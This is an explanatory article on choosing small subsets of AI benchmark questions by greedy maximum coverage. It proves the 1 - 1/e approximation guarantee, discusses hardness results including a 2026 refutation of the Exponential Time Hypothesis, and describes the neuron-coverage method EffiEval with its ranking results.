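# Greedy maximum-coverage selection of benchmark questions and its 1 - 1/e guarantee

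## Choosing a few questions from a large benchmark as a coverage problem

Greedy maximum-coverage selection reduces a large test for AI models to a small one. Such a test, called a benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and many benchmarks contain thousands of questions. The method starts from a record of what each question exercises in a model. It then adds questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that exercises the most that earlier choices missed. The same mathematics applies to other problems where a limited number of items, such as sensors, must together cover as much as possible. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a theorem which implies that the greedy method always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of questions.

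The main reason to use fewer questions is to save money. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once through the Intelligence Index, a set of nine evaluations, cost $3,013.30 in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The index has since changed, and its current version has 5,156 questions and tasks, or 6,252 attempts per model with repeats, by the counts in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Developers pay these costs repeatedly because they test many intermediate versions of a model during training.

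Much of this spending yields very little information. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, cites evidence that a subset of fewer than 20% of the questions in LongBench (long-document reading), GSM8K (school mathematics) or MMLU (general knowledge) gives results close to those of the full set. How far a benchmark can shrink depends heavily on its type. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports cuts of 100 to 200 times for static question-and-answer tests with the ranking of the models nearly intact, but only 2 to 3.5 times for tests of agents, where each item is a long multi-step task. The possible reduction also depends on which models take the test and what the evaluator wants to learn from it.

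### What the subset is for

Estimating a full-benchmark score without running every question requires a subset whose average is close to the full average. A random subset usually works. When Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, drew random tenths of 44 text benchmarks, the estimates were off by 3.17 percentage points on average, but a few draws were far off. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a draw that is too easy inflates every model's score at once, and testing more models does not average out the error.

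This shared inflation matters much less if the goal is only to rank models, because raising every score by about the same amount doesn't change their order. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), who proposed the coverage-based selection method *EffiEval*, argue that ranking is the right target anyway. If a model is good at coding, its score will fall on a subset with a smaller share of coding questions than the original, but that doesn't necessarily mean the subset is flawed. Their results on GSM8K show that a subset can rank models well but estimate their scores poorly. With 100 questions, their subset reproduced the order of 17 models better than the three alternatives, with a Kendall's tau of 0.96 against 0.80 to 0.87 (1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones). But it gave the worst score estimates of the four, off by 4.1 points compared with 2.9 for random subsets. The method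 did reasonably well by both measures on the other three benchmarks, so the two aims don't always conflict, but success at one isn't evidence of success at the other. Even a subset that preserves the overall order may swap two models that are close together.

A third sort of evaluator wants to make the model do as many different things as possible, so that any weakness is more likely to appear. Suppose that only 5 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions exercise some behavior. A random draw of 100 questions misses all five with probability 0.59. This hardly affects the score estimate, because those five questions carry half a percent of the total, but an evaluator who wants to see the behavior at least once will fail more often than not. People often guard against this by hand. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) reports an evaluation that would have taken about 200 days on local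 machines and took about 7 with a fixed random subset. That subset included 20 questions from each of the 14 categories of MMLU-Pro, so even the rarest category was represented. Coverage selection does the same thing with a much finer list of categories. It directly pursues only this third aim, and experiments are needed to find out whether it also helps with scores or rankings.

### Items, elements and the coverage function

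An *item* is one question that may enter the selection, and the *pool* $V$ is the set of all items. An *element* is one thing to cover, and the *universe* $U$ is the set of all elements that count. Each item $i$ covers some set of elements $C_i \subseteq U$. The *budget* $k$ is the number of items the evaluator can afford. For a selection $S \subseteq V$, the *coverage function* is the size of the union of the selected items' sets:

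$$f(S) = \Big|\bigcup_{i \in S} C_i\Big|$$

An element counts once even if five selected items cover it. The *maximum coverage problem* is to choose a set $S$ of at most $k$ items that makes $f(S)$ as large as possible. That largest value is the *optimum*, written OPT.

A small example has the whole difficulty in it. Take ten behaviors, numbered 1 to 10, and a pool of four questions:

- A covers {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
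- B covers {6, 7, 8, 9, 10}
- G covers {1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8}
- G′ covers {1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8}, the same set as G

Suppose the budget is two questions. A and B cover five behaviors each and all ten together, so OPT is 10. G and G′ cover six each, so rating each question by itself and keeping the top two selects G and G′. Together they still cover only six behaviors, because the second question adds nothing. The remaining four pairs cover eight each, so G and G′ are the worst of the six possible pairs.

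The ratings were correct, so more careful ones would not have helped. A question's contribution depends on which other questions are selected, and individual ratings don't capture that. The same problem occurs with real benchmarks. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared selection methods on a pool of 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks. They found that methods which rate each prompt separately (by difficulty, for example) and keep the highest-rated tend to draw their selections from a single benchmark.

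Elements need not all matter equally. If each element $u$ has a weight $w_u \geq 0$, the weighted coverage function adds up weights instead of counting:

$$f_w(S) = \sum_{u \,\in\, \bigcup_{i \in S} C_i} w_u$$

The plain version is the case where every weight is 1. Unequal weights can change the best choice. With a budget of one question and equal weights, the best choice in the example is G (or G′), which covers six behaviors. If behaviors 9 and 10 each have a weight of 3, perhaps because they are dangerous, B is worth 9 and G is still worth 6.

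### Diminishing gains

The *marginal gain* of an item $i$ is how much the objective rises when $i$ is added to the current selection $S$, $f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)$. For coverage, it is the number of elements that $i$ covers and $S$ does not. Question G has a marginal gain of 6 when the selection is empty, 3 when it contains only A, and 0 when it contains both A and B.

Two properties of the coverage function make it possible to prove things about it. It is *monotone*: adding an item never lowers it. In symbols, $f(S) \leq f(T)$ whenever $S \subseteq T$. It is also *submodular*: an item's marginal gain never grows as the selection grows. For every $S \subseteq T$ and every item $i$ outside $T$,

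$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\geq\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)$$

This is the economist's idea of diminishing returns, stated for sets. To see that coverage has both properties, write $C(S)$ for the union of the selected items' sets and suppose $S \subseteq T$:

1. Every element in $C(S)$ is also in $C(T)$, so $f(S) \leq f(T)$.
2. Any element of $C_i$ that is missing from $C(T)$ is also missing from $C(S)$, so $i$ gains at least as much on top of $S$ as on top of $T$.

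The same two lines apply to weighted coverage, as long as no weight is negative. With negative weights, a new item could lower the total, and both properties may fail.

### Why nobody simply computes the best selection

Checking every possible selection worked for four questions, but a pool of 61,498 prompts and a budget of 100 allow more than $10^{320}$ selections. There may be no fast method that works for every pool, because maximum coverage is *NP-hard*. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling, routing and logic puzzles. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular pool may still be easy.

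The usual response is to use a fast algorithm whose result is provably not too far from optimal. An *approximation guarantee* with ratio $\alpha$ means that on every instance, the algorithm's selection $S$ satisfies $f(S) \geq \alpha \cdot \text{OPT}$. In the four-question example, a ratio of 0.63 would require covering at least 6.3 behaviors, which means at least seven. The shortcut of keeping the two largest questions covers only six. It can do much worse on larger examples. If the pool holds $k$ copies of one large question and $k$ slightly smaller ones that don't overlap, the shortcut picks all the copies and covers little more than $1/k$ of what is possible.

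Such a ratio is a share of OPT, not of the universe. If even the best 100 questions in a pool cover only 40% of the elements, then 63% of the optimum is about 25% of the elements. No selection algorithm can cover a behavior that no question in the pool tests.

### Set cover, the reverse problem

People often confuse maximum coverage with the closely related *set cover* problem, which has no budget. The task in set cover is to cover the entire universe with as few items as possible. In the example, the answer is A and B, which is also the answer to maximum coverage with a budget of two. With a budget of one, the answer to maximum coverage is G, but no single question solves set cover, and the smallest full cover does not include G.

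An evaluator with a budget for 100 questions has a maximum coverage problem. An evaluator who insists that every listed behavior appear at least once has a set cover problem and must use as many questions as that requires. Wang and colleagues sometimes use a version in between, in which they set a target of 80% of the full benchmark's coverage and take the smallest number of questions at which their procedure reaches it.

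Set cover is also NP-hard, and the greedy rule works for it too, but with a different guarantee. To cover a universe of $n$ elements, the greedy rule can use up to $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$ times as many items as necessary, a factor that grows roughly like the natural logarithm of $n$. The factor is about 2.9 for ten elements and about 14 for a million. The 63% figure therefore bounds how much a fixed number of questions covers, but not how many extra questions an evaluator will need to reach a coverage target.

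### Three choices before the algorithm starts

The mathematics above works for any set of elements, so anyone applying it to a real benchmark has to choose what the elements are. Options in recent work include the neurons of a language model and the other questions in the pool. This choice largely determines what the coverage value means. A selection that covers 90% of a list of neurons has the same value of $f$ as one that covers 90% of a list of school subjects, but the two selections may otherwise have little in common.

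The next decision is when an item covers an element. Real measurements come in degrees, unlike the example, where a question either exercised a behavior or didn't. Neurons contribute to an answer by different amounts, and some pairs of questions are more similar than others. One option is to count everything above a threshold as covered, as Wang and colleagues do with neurons. A low threshold lets almost any question cover almost everything, while a high one makes the sets so small that they rarely overlap, which leaves the choice between questions nearly arbitrary. Another option is to keep the degrees, as Yao and colleagues do with similarity between questions. The objective is then no longer a plain count, though it can still be monotone and submodular.

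A coverage algorithm only selects questions, so the evaluator still needs a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. The simplest rule is a plain average, but it can mislead. If a model answers A, G and G′ correctly and fails B, it scores 75% on the full pool but only 50% on the optimal selection, A and B, because G′ counts towards the full score even though it duplicates G and adds no coverage. Other rules weight each selected question by the number of questions it represents, or use past results to predict the answers to the questions left out. Yao and colleagues average within each benchmark and then across benchmarks, dropping any benchmark with no selected questions. Their smallest budget is 70 prompts for 35 benchmarks, an average of two each, so a benchmark's score can easily depend on one question, or the benchmark can have no score at all.

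## The greedy algorithm and the proof of its 1 - 1/e bound

Greedy selection builds the subset one question at a time and never takes a choice back:

1. Start with the empty selection, $S_0 = \emptyset$.
2. Compute the marginal gain of every item outside the current selection, and add the item with the largest one. If several items tie, take any of them.
3. Repeat until the selection has $k$ items.

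In the four-question example with a budget of two, G and G′ start with a gain of 6, and A and B with a gain of 5. Greedy selection can take either G or G′ first. If it takes G, the gain of G′ drops to 0 because both cover the same behaviors. A would still add behaviors 4 and 5, and B would add 9 and 10, so they tie at 2. Adding either one brings coverage to 8 of the 10 behaviors.

That is two more than the two largest questions cover together, and two fewer than the optimum. Recomputing the gains avoids the duplicate but can't undo the first choice. G is the best single question but belongs to no optimal pair, so greedy selection can't reach the optimum after picking it. The 1978 theorem limits how much coverage such early mistakes can lose.

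### Why each pick closes at least 1/k of the gap

The *gap* is the difference between OPT and the current value. The proof relies on the fact that every greedy pick closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap.

For plain coverage, the argument takes only a few lines, and *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) includes it as a well-known result. The number of elements that the optimal selection covers and the greedy selection does not yet cover is at least the gap between their coverage. The $k$ optimal items together cover all of these elements, so at least one of those items covers $1/k$ of them or more. Greedy selection takes the largest gain available, so its next pick gains at least $1/k$ of the gap.

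Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved the theorem for any objective $f$ that is zero on the empty set, monotone and submodular, whether or not it counts elements. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, relies on the same three conditions when choosing whole benchmarks instead of questions. To prove this general version, let $O = \{o_1, \dots, o_k\}$ be an optimal selection, with $f(O) = \text{OPT}$, and let $S_i$ be the greedy selection after $i$ steps.

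1. Because $f$ is monotone, adding the greedy items to the optimal ones can't lower the value, so $\text{OPT} \leq f(S_i \cup O)$.
2. Now build $S_i \cup O$ from the other end. Start with $S_i$ and add $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_k$ one at a time. The value rises from $f(S_i)$ to $f(S_i \cup O)$ in $k$ marginal gains, some of which may be zero.
3. When $o_j$ joins, the selection already contains $S_i$ and the earlier optimal items. Because $f$ is submodular, $o_j$ gains no more there than it would on top of $S_i$ alone. Hence
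$$\text{OPT} \;\leq\; f(S_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[f(S_i \cup \{o_j\}) - f(S_i)\big]$$
4. The $k$ gains in this sum add up to at least $\text{OPT} - f(S_i)$, so the largest of them is at least $1/k$ of that. The next greedy pick gains at least as much:
$$f(S_{i+1}) - f(S_i) \;\geq\; \frac{\text{OPT} - f(S_i)}{k}$$

Each step therefore leaves at most a share $1 - 1/k$ of the previous gap. The gap starts at OPT, because $f(\emptyset) = 0$, and after $k$ steps it is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k \cdot \text{OPT}$. In other words,

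$$f(S_k) \;\geq\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] \text{OPT} \;\geq\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \text{OPT}$$

The last inequality uses the fact that $1 - x \leq e^{-x}$ for every $x$, here with $x = 1/k$.

In the example, the gap starts at 10, so the first pick has to close at least 5, and G closes 6. The gap is then 4, so the second pick has to close at least 2, and A closes exactly 2. For a budget of two, the formula guarantees 75% of OPT, or 7.5 behaviors when OPT is 10. Behaviors come in whole numbers, so greedy selection must cover at least 8, and here it covers exactly 8.

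### What goes wrong without the assumptions

The proof uses monotonicity only in step 1, which requires $S_i \cup O$ to be worth at least as much as $O$. This can fail if an evaluator subtracts a penalty for each long question, because a question that adds value when the greedy algorithm picks it can lower the value of a larger set.

Step 3 depends on submodularity, and failures there can be much worse. For example, an objective might be worth 1 if the selection contains two particular questions and 0 otherwise. Every question then has a first gain of zero, so greedy selection cannot tell which ones to pick and may finish with neither of the two. Practical greedy methods can have this problem too. *GreedTok Is a 0.3287-Approximation, and Greedy Tokenizers Lose Order 1/log k* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) studies how to choose the text fragments, or tokens, in which a language model reads,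 a task where one early choice can block two better ones. The greedy method saves at least 32.87% of the tokens that the best choice would save, and no guarantee above about 33.9% is possible.

The proof bounds the improvement over the empty selection, which equals the selection's score only when $f(\emptyset) = 0$. Adding 90 to the coverage function in the example raises the greedy score from 8 to 98 and the optimum from 10 to 100. The greedy score therefore rises from 80% to 98% of the optimum, although the selection is the same.

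No step uses how $f$ came about, so the bound holds whether or not the objective measures anything worth having.

### What the bound is worth at different budgets

The exact bound is highest for small budgets and falls towards $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ as the budget $k$ grows. The last column shows how many greedy picks are enough to guarantee 90% of the coverage of the best $k$ items.

| Budget $k$ | Guaranteed share of OPT after $k$ picks | Picks that guarantee 90% of OPT |
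|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.750 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 230 |

That column comes from the same proof, because the argument about the gap doesn't have to stop at $k$ steps. If greedy selection takes $\ell$ items and the comparison remains the best $k$, then

$$f(S_\ell) \;\geq\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{\ell}\right] \text{OPT}_k \;\geq\; \left(1 - e^{-\ell/k}\right) \text{OPT}_k$$

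where $\text{OPT}_k$ is the optimum for a budget of $k$. Taking twice as many items guarantees 86%. Reaching 90% takes about $2.3k$ items, because $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and 99% takes twice that again. An evaluator who wants to be sure of 90% of what the best 100 questions cover should therefore plan for 230 questions. That is still a small test if the pool holds tens of thousands. But the best 230 questions may cover considerably more than the best 100, and against them the guarantee is again only about 63%.

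The formula also explains the logarithm in the guarantee for set cover. If $k$ items can cover a universe of $n$ elements, the greedy selection leaves fewer than $n e^{-\ell/k}$ elements uncovered after $\ell$ picks. Once $\ell$ reaches $k \ln n$, the number uncovered is below one, so every element is covered. For the ten behaviors, which two questions can cover, this guarantees full coverage within five picks, and greedy selection needs three (G, A and B).

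The rule for the next pick doesn't depend on $k$, so one long greedy run produces a ranked list that works for many budgets. The first 50 questions have the guarantee for a budget of 50. An evaluator who later finds money for 50 more can add the next 50 on the list, and the full 100 have the guarantee for a budget of 100. Optimal selections can't always be extended this way. In the example, G is the best single question but isn't in the best pair.

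### A pool where greedy selection only just reaches the bound

A more careful proof can't improve the formula, because some pools meet it exactly. For a budget of two, take eight elements and three questions:

- P covers {1, 2, 3, 4}
- Q covers {5, 6, 7, 8}
- R covers {1, 2, 5, 6}

P and Q together cover all eight. P, Q and R each start with a gain of 4, and an unlucky tie-break picks R first. P and Q would then each add only 2, so whichever is picked second, the selection covers 6 of 8, exactly 0.750.

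The example also works without a tie. If we replace every element with 100 copies of itself and let R cover one additional element that no other question covers, R covers 401 elements, while P and Q cover 400 each. Greedy selection must therefore choose R first. It ends up covering 601 elements, while P and Q together cover 800. The ratio is about 0.751, and it approaches 0.75 as the number of copies grows.

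The same trap works for three questions. Let three focused questions cover 9 elements each without overlap, 27 in all. Then add two broad questions. One covers 3 elements from each of the focused questions' sets, and the other covers 2 different elements from each set. If the ties go badly again, the picks run as follows:

1. The broad question with 3 elements per set ties with the focused questions at 9, and greedy selection takes it.
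2. Each focused question now has 6 uncovered elements. The other broad question also gains 6, and greedy selection takes that one too.
3. Each focused question has 4 uncovered elements left, and one of them fills the last place.

The total is 19 of 27, or 0.704, as in the table. For any larger $k$, the construction uses $k - 1$ broad questions, each covering $1/k$ of what is still uncovered in every focused question's set. As $k$ grows, the greedy share falls toward $1 - 1/e$.

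In a benchmark, the worst case involves questions that touch a little of every topic and look as good as the specialized questions at each greedy step. The full loss occurs only if the overlaps are arranged very evenly. There's no particular reason to expect this in a real benchmark, and Smola found that greedy selection came much closer to the optimum on real score data than the theorem guarantees. An evaluator can also compute a tighter bound for a particular pool after running the algorithm.

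### How the theorem came about

The bound is older than the paper best known for it. The facility location objective credits every item with its similarity to the most similar selected item. Smola traces this objective to a 1977 paper by Gérard Cornuéjols, Marshall Fisher and George Nemhauser. They studied where a company should keep its bank accounts so that its checks take as long as possible to clear, and they proved the bound $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$ for greedy selection on that problem.

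The general theorem was circulating before that paper appeared in print. The sequel to the 1978 paper, Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), cites the first part as a University of Louvain discussion paper dated July 1976. The general version extended the result to a class of objectives. Once submodularity had been identified as the property that the proof needs, nobody had to redo the argument for each application.

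A definition of the time looks different from the one about shrinking gains. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, call $f$ submodular if, for all selections $S$ and $T$,

$$f(S) + f(T) \;\geq\; f(S \cup T) + f(S \cap T)$$

The two definitions are equivalent. To derive shrinking gains from the inequality for unions and intersections, suppose $S \subseteq T$, take an item $i$ outside $T$, and apply the inequality to $S \cup \{i\}$ and $T$. Their union is $T \cup \{i\}$ and their intersection is $S$, so $f(S \cup \{i\}) + f(T) \geq f(T \cup \{i\}) + f(S)$. Rearranging gives $f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \geq f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)$.

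In 1998 Dorit Hochbaum and Anu Pathria showed that greedy selection for coverage problems still has a guarantee when its picks aren't the best available. If every pick gains at least a share $\beta$ of the largest possible gain, each step closes at least $\beta/k$ of the remaining gap to the optimum, and the guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\beta}$. For example, if every pick's gain is within 10% of the best, the selection is guaranteed to reach 59% of the maximum coverage.

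Nemhauser and Wolsey also asked whether a different algorithm could do better. They considered a family of methods that try every possible set of $q$ items as a starting point, complete each one greedily and keep the best result. For a budget of $k$, this guarantees a share of

$$1 - \frac{k-q}{k}\left(\frac{k-q-1}{k-q}\right)^{k-q}$$

With $q = 0$ this is plain greedy selection, and with $q = k - 1$ it is an exhaustive search that finds the optimum. Values in between improve the guarantee too little to justify the extra computation. For a budget of 100 questions, trying every possible first question raises the guarantee from 63.4% to 63.8% and multiplies the computation by roughly the size of the pool. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that no algorithm with the same order of computations can guarantee more for monotone submodular objectives in general. Their result does not by itself rule out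 a better guarantee for plain coverage, which is a special case.

### Feige's proof that no fast algorithm does better

Feige proved that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm for maximum coverage can guarantee a share of $1 - 1/e + \varepsilon$ of OPT unless P = NP. This holds even for an algorithm that only estimates the number OPT, without producing a selection.

The proof starts from *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. The formula consists of clauses with three parts each, and an assignment makes every variable true or false. An earlier result, the PCP theorem, implies that a cruder question about such formulas is already NP-hard: telling formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas where every assignment fails at least a certain fixed share of the clauses. Feige translates a formula of this kind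 into a pool of items and a budget, so that:

- if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, a selection within the budget covers the entire universe;
- if every assignment fails at least the fixed share of clauses, no selection within the budget covers much more than $1 - 1/e$ of the universe.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed 64% of the optimum on every pool. With suitable parameters in the translation, it would cover at least 64% of the universe when the formula is satisfiable and less than 64% when the formula is far from satisfiable. Running it would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

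The number $1 - 1/e$ comes from the way the items overlap. Feige's universe consists of many blocks, whose elements are strings of digits from 0 to $h - 1$. Within a block, an item covers all strings with a certain digit in a certain position, which make up $1/h$ of the block. If $h$ items refer to the same position, one for each digit, they cover the whole block without overlapping. If they refer to $h$ different positions instead, they overlap like independent random sets, and a random string is left uncovered with probability $(1 - 1/h)^h$. They then cover only $1 - (1 - 1/h)^h$ of the block, the same expression as in the greedy bound.

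A satisfying assignment determines which position to use in every block so that the items fit together. If the formula is far from satisfiable, no selection can fit together in too many blocks, because that would require a consistent set of answers about the formula, and none exists. Most blocks then get items for different positions, and coverage drops to about 63%.

Feige's theorem, like NP-hardness, concerns the worst case, so a particular pool may allow more than 63%. The theorem also applies only to polynomial-time algorithms. Exhaustive search can find the optimum if the budget is small enough or there is enough time to run it.

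### What the 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Several results on how much running time a better guarantee requires assumed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which was refuted in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. On October 26, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation with a computer-checked proof.

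Feige's theorem still holds, because it assumes only that P and NP differ. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute ETH, but the running time is still far above any polynomial. The algorithm has no practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

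The results that do lose their support concern slower algorithms. Trying all selections of $k$ items takes about $N^k$ steps for an input of size $N$. Researchers in *parameterized complexity* ask whether $T(k) \cdot N^{O(1)}$ steps would be enough, where $T$ can be any function of $k$ but the exponent of $N$ does not depend on $k$. A problem with such an algorithm is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or FPT. For maximum coverage, Manurangsi (2019) concluded in *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* that no algorithm with even $T(k) \cdot N^{o(k)}$ steps guarantees more than $1 - 1/e$, including when $k$ items are known to cover the whole universe. A better guarantee would therefore have required something close to exhaustive search.

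That result assumes Gap-ETH, a stronger version of ETH. Under Gap-ETH, no algorithm with $2^{o(n)}$ steps can tell satisfiable formulas from formulas where every assignment fails a fixed share of the clauses. An algorithm that decides 3-SAT exactly can do this too, so the refutation of ETH also refuted Gap-ETH. An earlier and weaker running-time bound for maximum coverage, by Vincent Cohen-Addad and colleagues, also assumes Gap-ETH. As recently as January 2026, *FPT Approximations for Connected Maximum Coverage* (2026) cited Manurangsi's result as showing that the factor $1 - 1/e$ is tight in FPT time, which the result no longer shows.

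Even if ETH is false, a theorem that assumes it may still have a true conclusion, as Computational Complexity points out. Several groups have been looking for assumptions that could replace ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a hypothesis from 1990, equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. They recover many old bounds with slightly smaller exponents.

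Manurangsi's bound doesn't follow so easily. The proof divides the $n$ variables of a formula into $k$ groups of roughly $n/k$ variables each and creates an item for each way of assigning values to a group's variables, so $N$ is roughly $2^{n/k}$. An algorithm that improves on exhaustive search only slightly, with $N^{k/\log k}$ steps, would then solve the formula problem in about $2^{n/\log k}$ steps. That would have contradicted Gap-ETH, but the hypothesis from 1990 permits it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) rederives other ETH-based bounds from the main assumption of parameterized complexity, that finding $k$ mutually connected points in a network is not FPT, but its lists of problems don't include maximum coverage.

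One older route never needed ETH. Problems that are *W[1]-hard* are at least as hard, in the FPT sense, as finding those $k$ connected points. Karthik C. S., Lee and Manurangsi (2024) showed in *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP* that beating $1 - 1/e$ is W[1]-hard if the *Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis* is true. The hypothesis states that, for puzzles with $k$ variables and constraints between pairs of them, it is W[1]-hard to tell fully solvable puzzles from those where every attempt violates at least 1% of the constraints. The paper also proves a converse: if any constant guarantee below 100% is W[1]-hard to achieve for maximum coverage, the hypothesis follows. Proving that beating $1 - 1/e$ is W[1]-hard would therefore also prove the hypothesis, which is a major open problem. The best evidence that no FPT algorithm solves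 the puzzle problem came from a proof under ETH, so that evidence is gone as well.

Karthik C. S. and colleagues prove, without assuming ETH or the hypothesis about puzzles, that it is W[1]-hard to guarantee a share that approaches 100% as the budget grows, however slowly, such as $1 - 1/\log k$. It is open whether an FPT algorithm can guarantee a fixed share above $1 - 1/e$, such as 70% or even 99%.

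## Covering a model's neurons and internal features

In EffiEval, Wang and colleagues use a language model's neurons as the elements to cover. This model, called the *indicator model*, answers every question in the pool, and each question covers the neurons that contributed most to its answer. Greedy selection then picks questions to cover as many neurons as possible. The method assumes that an activated neuron is a sign that the question exercises a capability, and that other models have roughly the same capabilities as the indicator model.

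### From an answer to a set of neurons

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each of its layers contains a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state in proportion to that number. After the last layer, a matrix turns the internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. EffiEval uses this structure as follows:

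1. The indicator model, normally Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers each question in the pool once.
2. For every token of the answer, each neuron receives a contribution score, which is the amount it directly added to the score of that token.
3. A neuron joins the question's set if its contribution exceeds the cutoff for its layer on at least one token.
4. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the question whose set contains the most neurons not yet covered.

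For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and output token $y$, the contribution score is

$$c_{i,l}(y) = a_{i,l} \cdot \big(W_U\, v_{i,l}\big)_y$$

where $a_{i,l}$ is the neuron's activation just before the model produces $y$, $v_{i,l}$ is the vector that the neuron adds, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the token scores. The formula counts only direct effects. A neuron may also matter because later layers build on what it computed, and the score ignores this.

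In step 3, Wang and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each question and layer. They sort the scores of all the layer's neurons on all tokens of the answer into one list and keep only the highest scores. The number they keep equals 0.1% of the number of neurons in the layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, so they keep 14 scores per layer. A question can therefore cover at most 448 of the model's 458,752 neurons, however long the answer is. A fixed cutoff would favor questions with long answers, because every additional token would give every neuron another chance to pass it.

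A long answer may cover slightly fewer neurons than a short one, because one neuron can take several of the 14 highest scores in a layer by scoring highly on several tokens. If the answer is a single token, those 14 scores belong to 14 different neurons. Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect of length. The closest test is in *Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the underlying index. They compared sets of 600, 900 and 1,200 short or long texts and found no significant difference in the number of activated neurons, but they don't specify whether they measured the length of the question or the answer.

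### The index behind the method

The quantity that EffiEval maximizes is the *Model Utility Index* (Cao and colleagues call it the Model Utilization Index), which is the share of a model's neurons that a set of questions activates:

$$\text{MUI}(S) = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{i \in S} C_i\big|}{\text{number of neurons in the model}}$$

The denominator is the same for every selection, so maximizing the index is exactly the maximum coverage problem.

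Cao and colleagues designed the index to measure a model's effort, reasoning that a capable model should need fewer of its neurons to solve a given set of problems. Across general-purpose models, they found that the index falls as accuracy rises. Their fitted curve is $\text{MUI} = 26.05 - 3.53 \ln P$, with both the index and the accuracy $P$ in percent. When the index is used to select questions, the model stays fixed and a higher value indicates more varied questions. In their experiments, about 600 questions that mixed mathematics, coding and general knowledge activated as many neurons as 1,200 questions from only one of these areas.

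When Wang and colleagues replace the fixed budget with their target of 80% coverage, the number of questions that EffiEval needs varies enormously:

| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Needed for 80% coverage | Share of the pool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 10,042 | 125 | 1.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 2,082 | 14.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 332 | 28.3% |
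| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 446 | 33.8% |

The 80% is a share of the neurons that at least one question in the pool activates, and those neurons are a small part of the model. Cao and colleagues found that all of MMLU activates 18.0% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about 83,000), and all of GSM8K activates 3.5% (about 16,000).

### How well the selected questions rank models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on these four benchmarks with 17 models, from Vicuna-7B, released in 2023, to GPT-4o and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with random selection, k-means clustering of the questions by text similarity, and two published subsets, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, which were selected using past results from many models. They averaged five runs for each method with a random component, including their own. The table below shows the results with 100 questions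 per benchmark. Each cell gives Kendall's tau between the subset's ranking and the full benchmark's ranking, followed by the mean error of the scores in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Random | Clustering | tinyBenchmarks | EffiEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 0.874 (2.88) | 0.870 (2.76) | 0.796 (2.12) | 0.959 (4.07) |
| ARC | 0.865 (2.88) | 0.872 (2.78) | 0.851 (3.29) | 0.874 (2.27) |
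| HellaSwag | 0.910 (3.35) | 0.915 (3.30) | 0.912 (6.78) | 0.925 (3.09) |
| MMLU | 0.858 (3.59) | 0.865 (4.59) | 0.878 (2.95) | 0.891 (3.45) |

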